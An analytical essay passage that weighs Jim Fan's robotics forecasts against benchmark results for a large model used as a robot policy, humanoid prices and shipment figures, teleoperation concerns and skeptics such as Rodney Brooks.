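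A result from another benchmark, *RoboMME*, favours a single model. The benchmark tests tasks that require memory, such as counting. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts when it moved the arm itself. A three-tier system that used Astra only as a planner had reached 79.1%. The systems differed in other ways, but the result shows that handing the movements to another part of the system isn't always an advantage.

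Speed is the best argument for keeping two models. In Galbot's walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours in total. The simulator kept pausing during that time, and none of the five attempts reached the goal. GR00T 2 Turbo, the version that runs on a humanoid, is about 150 times faster than Astra's average on RoboLab-120. Even Fan's guess of one decision a second for system two was optimistic for a model this large.

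Researchers disagree about whether this will last. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and action. Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, thought Astra was too slow to react to sudden changes. The model is also far too big to run on a robot, which would probably need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

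### Reasoning first, or a foundation agent

Fan's keynote is consistent with the view that reasoning came before motor skill and is now helping to improve it. Language models became good at planning and code first, and they now write robot programs, build simulations and correct GR00T 2's mistakes. They are worst at fast, precise control of hands, which Fan expected to come last.

The other reading is that the foundation agent, one model for many skills, bodies and worlds, is arriving by a route Fan didn't forecast. Astra can use ordinary computer software, which was the aim of World of Bits, and Galbot tested it on robots ranging from hands to humanoids. Astra followed 92% of the instructions in one navigation test. Fan had expected to train such an agent in many simulated worlds. In 2024 he also planned to build on frontier models by adding robot actions to them, but Astra could already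 choose useful actions without fine-tuning for the tests. OpenAI may have included robot data in Astra's original training, since the company had a robotics research team until November, when it moved those researchers into its main model group.

For now the first reading is more convincing. Astra has much of the breadth of a foundation agent, but Fan wanted a model that masters its skills. Astra can't yet make a robot walk reliably and struggles to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. The forecast has no deadline, so it remains open.

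The balance could change quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second in its index of robot skill, ahead of every specialised robot model. Performance on precision tasks had not measurably improved in the year to August 2026, but over the next three months the leading model's odds of success in Playground's index rose 21-fold. Playground sells robot evaluations, so it benefits from interest in such rankings, but it also says robots are still slow and most real-robot tasks remain unsolved. If general models keep gaining precision and become much faster, robots may need a separate motor model only to save money or to work offline.

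## Humanoids in daily life and the 2040 date

Fan has concentrated on motor models for humanoid robots, and he gave Sequoia Capital two main reasons in 2024. People have built restaurants, factories, hospitals and tools for their own bodies, so a good enough humanoid could in principle do any task a person can. There is also more training data for human-like hands, because many videos show people using their hands and very few show robot grippers. What a model learns from human hands should transfer more easily to a robot with similar ones. Fan planned to adapt the model to simpler robot arms later.

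Both reasons apply more to hands than to legs. EgoScale learned finger movements from human video, and those movements are as useful on a wheeled robot as on a walking one. Some robots sold for factory work have two arms on a wheeled base, so they can't climb stairs but don't have to balance on two feet.

### Cheaper bodies

In 2024 Fan forecast that humanoid hardware would mature and become affordable within two to three years, and the forecast looks right about price. In July 2026 he pointed out that Walmart listed the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, for $40,000. Honda's ASIMO had cost about $2 million twenty years earlier. According to humanoid.guide, he expects prices to keep falling towards the cost of the raw materials.

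The Norwegian-American company 1X already charges half as much for NEO, a humanoid for the home, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month, according to Mielnik's *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026). AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is roughly $31,000 per humanoid, counting revenue from anything else the company sold.

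Fan's $40,000 price ceiling can't hold for every humanoid, because any company could build a more expensive one. It seems much more likely to hold for the cheapest models.

The hardware has also become more capable. NEO's hand and wrist can move in 25 independent ways, compared with about 27 for a person's, and its sensors detect pressure and slipping. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) describes demonstrations in which NEO screwed in a light bulb and picked grapes, but calls the robot slow at housework. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, notes that such hands still need reliable autonomy before they can handle everyday chores.

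There is less evidence about how long the robots last. Fan joked in April 2026 that a robot yields about three hours of data a day "only when the robot god is merciful", which suggests his team's robots often stop working, though he didn't give a breakdown rate. AgiBot's half-size X2 reportedly works more than ten hours a day as a shopping guide in ASDA stores, but guiding customers puts less strain on a robot than lifting and gripping.

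### Who buys humanoids

Humanoid shipments are growing very quickly, though analysts disagree about the numbers. For 2025, the research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026), while its rival IDC counted about 18,000 (Jiemian, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*).

The estimates for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives IDC's figure as nearly 25,000 and reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a humanoid, such as whether a wheeled robot with two arms counts.

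How humanoids are used matters more for Fan's forecast than the exact number shipped. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates total shipments at just over 22,000 and breaks them down by application. The unit numbers below are approximations calculated from its percentages.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
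| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Everything else, including private homes, accounts for at most about 3%. The largest group also includes robots that companies buy to record training data. If Fan is right that teleoperation will soon be negligible, robot makers could lose some of those customers before homes and factories are ready to replace them.

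Chinese companies dominate the market. AgiBot and Unitree together shipped about three-quarters of Counterpoint's total. American makers were far behind in 2025. Omdia's market shares, listed in Robotics and Automation News (2026), imply about 260 robots for Figure and 130 each for Agility and Tesla. IT Brief UK reports even lower numbers from IDC, with Figure and Agility having shipped only tens of robots, mostly for pilots, and Tesla still testing its own internally.

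Even with this growth, humanoids are far from being as common as iPhones, the comparison Fan made. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. IDC forecasts over 750,000 by 2030, which would require sales to nearly double every year. Gizmochina (2026) cites an Omdia forecast of almost 2.6 million a year by 2035, about 1% of current iPhone sales. If shipments doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, they would pass 200 million, roughly Apple's annual iPhone sales, in 2038. Fan said "10 years or more" and meant all intelligent robots, so these figures don't contradict him, but humanoids alone are unlikely to reach that number by 2034.

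### Factories, homes and hidden operators

Humanoids have so far been most useful where the task changes little. At a factory in Nanchang, AgiBot's wheeled G2 tests tablets' sound, radio emissions and connections at the pace of the production line. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) says the robot works independently, but gives no failure rate. AgiBot also has more than 300 robots performing and giving tours at a theme park.

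According to Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote with ChatGPT's help, Hyundai plans to use Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoids for repetitive and dangerous work in its Georgia plant in 2028, and for more complex assembly by 2030. This fits Fan's expectation that robots would succeed in factories before homes.

Homes are harder, and it matters there whether a robot acts on its own or is operated remotely. In July 2026 Mielnik reported that 1X planned to get its NEO robot into American homes by the end of the year, with operators controlling it at first. In October the Russian technology magazine Computerra (2026) described NEO as already on sale but controlled by a person in a virtual-reality headset. An operator who can see into someone's kitchen is the kind of privacy problem Fan warned about in 2024, along with price, safety and regulation. Prices have fallen quickly, but the other obstacles remain.

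Promotional videos are poor evidence of autonomy. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers. Only three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. Without a label, viewers can't tell whether someone was steering the robot.

Deepu Talla, vice president for robotics and edge AI at Nvidia, where Fan also works, gave reporters in Seoul a more direct assessment on 9 November 2026, the day of Fan's "summer" keynote in Austin. 권서아 (2026) reports for the Korean news site iNews24 that Talla thought self-driving cars and mobile warehouse robots had reached early commercial use, but extremely precise work with five fingers had not. He said the robot's "brain" wasn't good enough and that considerable research and innovation were still needed.

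Talla also said that before companies can deploy robots by the million, the robots must be accurate at many tasks, be safe and make economic sense, and people must feel comfortable around them. He stressed that robots must also repeat tasks reliably, not just do them once.

This is consistent with Fan's 2024 forecast, in which he allowed a decade for household help and expected the AI to become the main problem once the hardware was affordable. But it makes his newer forecast, that robots will pass a physical Turing test by April 2029, look ambitious.

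### Huang's "ChatGPT moment"

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has been more optimistic than either of them, and his wording barely changed over 21 months. In January 2025 he said robotics' "ChatGPT moment" was "around the corner". A year later, Fortune noted that a press release quoted him saying the moment "is here", while in his speech on the same occasion he said it was "nearly here". By October 2026 it was "fast approaching", according to *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026).

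Fan's "GPT-3 moment" is a different, easier milestone. GPT-3 was a research breakthrough used mainly by developers, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the public about two and a half years later. If robotics kept that interval, the window Fan gave in 2024 for the breakthrough would put a ChatGPT moment between early 2029 and early 2030. When Huang first said the ChatGPT moment was around the corner, it was still about four years away by Fan's analogy.

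Mass adoption would probably take longer for robots than for ChatGPT, which reached 100 million monthly users in two months. OODA Loop's *Don’t hold your breath for robots’ ChatGPT moment* uses this comparison to question Huang's claim. People could try ChatGPT in a browser within minutes, but someone has to manufacture, deliver and repair every robot.

### Three steps to the end of robotics

In his April 2026 talk, Fan divided the remaining work into three achievements. *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (Sugi, 2026) summarises them as the physical Turing test, a "physical API" and physical auto-research. Fan gave a separate estimate only for the first, which he said was two to three years away.

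In this version, a robot passes the physical Turing test only if people can't distinguish its work from a person's across a wide range of activities. Restoring one wrecked house and serving dinner would be a good demonstration but wouldn't be enough. The test also needs a rule against remote operators, or a robot steered by a skilled person could pass without any intelligence of its own.

Even in one house, a robot would need to be very reliable. If the job takes 500 separate actions and any uncorrected mistake spoils the result, the robot would have to get each action right about 99.98% of the time to succeed nine times in ten. That is about one failure in 4,700 actions. GR00T 2 failed about once in 20 attempts after five demonstrations. A robot that notices and repairs its mistakes can do the job with a much lower success rate per action, which is why supervision by a reasoning model is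 so important to Fan's schedule.

The second step, the physical API, would let people direct fleets of robots through software. An API is the set of commands through which one program uses another. Fan imagines factories that turn a design file into a finished product without people, and laboratories that run chemistry or biology experiments on command. AgiBot's inspection robots do useful work on one production line. With a physical API, the factory could switch them to a different product by sending new instructions, without engineers rebuilding the line.

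Nvidia is building some of the shared software this would need. According to Rojas, Nvidia's October 2026 release includes a reference humanoid and a common runtime (the software that runs on the robot), and ABB, KUKA and Universal Robots are among the companies building on the platform. Common software makes a fleet easier to control, but it doesn't give the robots skills they lack.

In the third step, robots would design, improve and build their own successors, faster and better than people could. Nvidia's ENPIRE is an early piece of this, putting physical robots through the kind of experimental loop that AI agents run in software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls it a crude self-improvement loop. Improving a robot's skills is still a long way from designing a better motor, finding suppliers and assembling the next robot.

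Bernt Børnich of 1X told the All-In podcast that his current bet was three years until robots build robots, data centres and chip factories. He sells humanoids, and his estimate is far shorter than Fan's.

### The arithmetic behind 2040

Fan arrived at 2040 by noting that AI took 14 years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to agents doing research in 2026, then counting forward another 14. He also said that technology advances exponentially and that he was 95% certain robotics would reach the end of its technology tree by 2040.

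Fan's argument includes no reason for the two intervals to match. The first covers progress from image recognition to software research, while the second has to cover hands, factories and self-building machines. The end date also depends on the starting point. Counting from Hans Moravec's 1988 book gives 38 years to 2026 and an end date of 2064. AlexNet is a more sensible start because it began the deep-learning methods that Fan uses, but one interval from one field can't support 95% confidence by itself.

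Fan compares today's robotics with language models in 2020, which suggests a date earlier than 2040. Language models took six years to get from GPT-3 to automated research, and at the same pace robotics would reach physical auto-research in 2032. The 2040 date would then leave eight years for slow hardware and other delays. This is probably the best defence of Fan's confidence, although Sugi's summary doesn't attribute this argument to him.

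The exponential argument is weaker, because faster progress shortens the wait only if the remaining problems don't become harder at a similar rate. Going from 95% to 99.98% reliability may take more work than reaching 95% did.

The likelihood of the 2040 date also depends on what "solved" means. If it means that robots can do most household and factory tasks about as well as people, 14 years is plausible. Fan's roadmap goes further, because in its last step robots build better robots without human limits. All three steps must be complete by 2040, so each must be at least 95% likely by then, which is very high confidence for a step that has barely begun. But his claim doesn't require a robot in every home, so mass adoption could come later without proving him wrong.

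### Would faster AI research help?

AI research can shorten the wait only for the work it speeds up. Suppose robotics would otherwise take 14 years, AI can accelerate a fraction f of the work, and it makes that part s times faster. The new wait is

14 × [(1 − f) + f/s] years

If AI made half the work ten times faster, the wait would fall to 7.7 years. If it sped up only a quarter of the work by that much, the wait would still be almost 11 years. These fractions are guesses, but even infinitely fast software research can't remove the time spent building and testing machines.

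Talla said that virtual copies of factories let engineers test thousands of situations at once without damaging equipment. But simulations never match the real world exactly, so the final tests have to happen on real robots.

Large fleets can shorten those tests too. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours takes about three million hours of operation without such an accident. Running around the clock, a single robot would need over 340 years, and 10,000 robots would need less than two weeks. But a company needs safe and useful robots before it can put 10,000 of them among people, and a major redesign means repeating much of the test. Børnich sees a similar dependence in training, where a robot has to be good enough for customers to pay for before a large fleet can gather the data to improve it.

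Manufacturing also causes delays. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype, designing it for mass production and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are separate challenges. It had still made 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, so production no longer looks like the main constraint. For the next few years, the main constraint is more likely to be how reliably the robots can do tasks, which faster AI research can help improve. Testing and manufacturing should matter more towards the end of Fan's roadmap, when the robots have to build their replacements.

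### Brooks's case against dexterous humanoids

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, expects much slower progress. In a set of predictions running to January 2036, he writes, "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He also thinks walking humanoids will remain unsafe to be near unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanical systems. In January 2025 he wrote that humanoids wouldn't take people's jobs for decades.

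Brooks's objection depends on the word "deployable". It leaves room for an impressive laboratory hand, but a product has to work every day in places its designers have never seen. His main precedent is the self-driving car. In 2017, executives named dates for fully autonomous cars, and by January 2025 they had missed every deadline that had passed. According to reports he cites, the driverless taxis that did arrive still had people monitoring them remotely and giving advice every mile or two. That help costs money, as NEO's operators do.

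Brooks rode in a Waymo car in 2012 and used the company's driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2024. Self-driving cars therefore took about 12 years to go from a working prototype to a limited service with remote help. Fan gives robots 14 years to master physical work in general and start building their successors.

The best reply is that the missed dates didn't mean the technology would never work. Talla says Tesla's system can now drive for three to five hours without intervention, although he thinks it needs more time to cope with every city and meet regulations. Household robots may also start earlier, because dropping a shirt is far less serious than crashing a car. Their makers could sell them for a few safe jobs and expand from there. That wouldn't help with jobs involving hot pans or frail people, where mistakes can cause serious injuries.

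Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robot-model company Physical Intelligence, takes this gradual view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that giving robots narrower jobs would let companies deploy them sooner. His median estimate for full home automation was about five years, and he thought it would probably take less than ten. He also said the timing depended on unsolved research questions. His company benefits if investors believe the shorter estimate.

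Brooks is more convincing about the next few years, since NEO still relies on operators and Talla sees a large gap in precise handwork. His forecast for 2036 is harder to defend after the progress in robot models during 2026. His safety objection concerns machines that walk, so wheeled bases could avoid much of it. The physical Turing test should settle part of the disagreement early. If an autonomous robot passes Fan's full version by April 2029, almost seven years before Brooks's date, he will have been wrong about dexterity.
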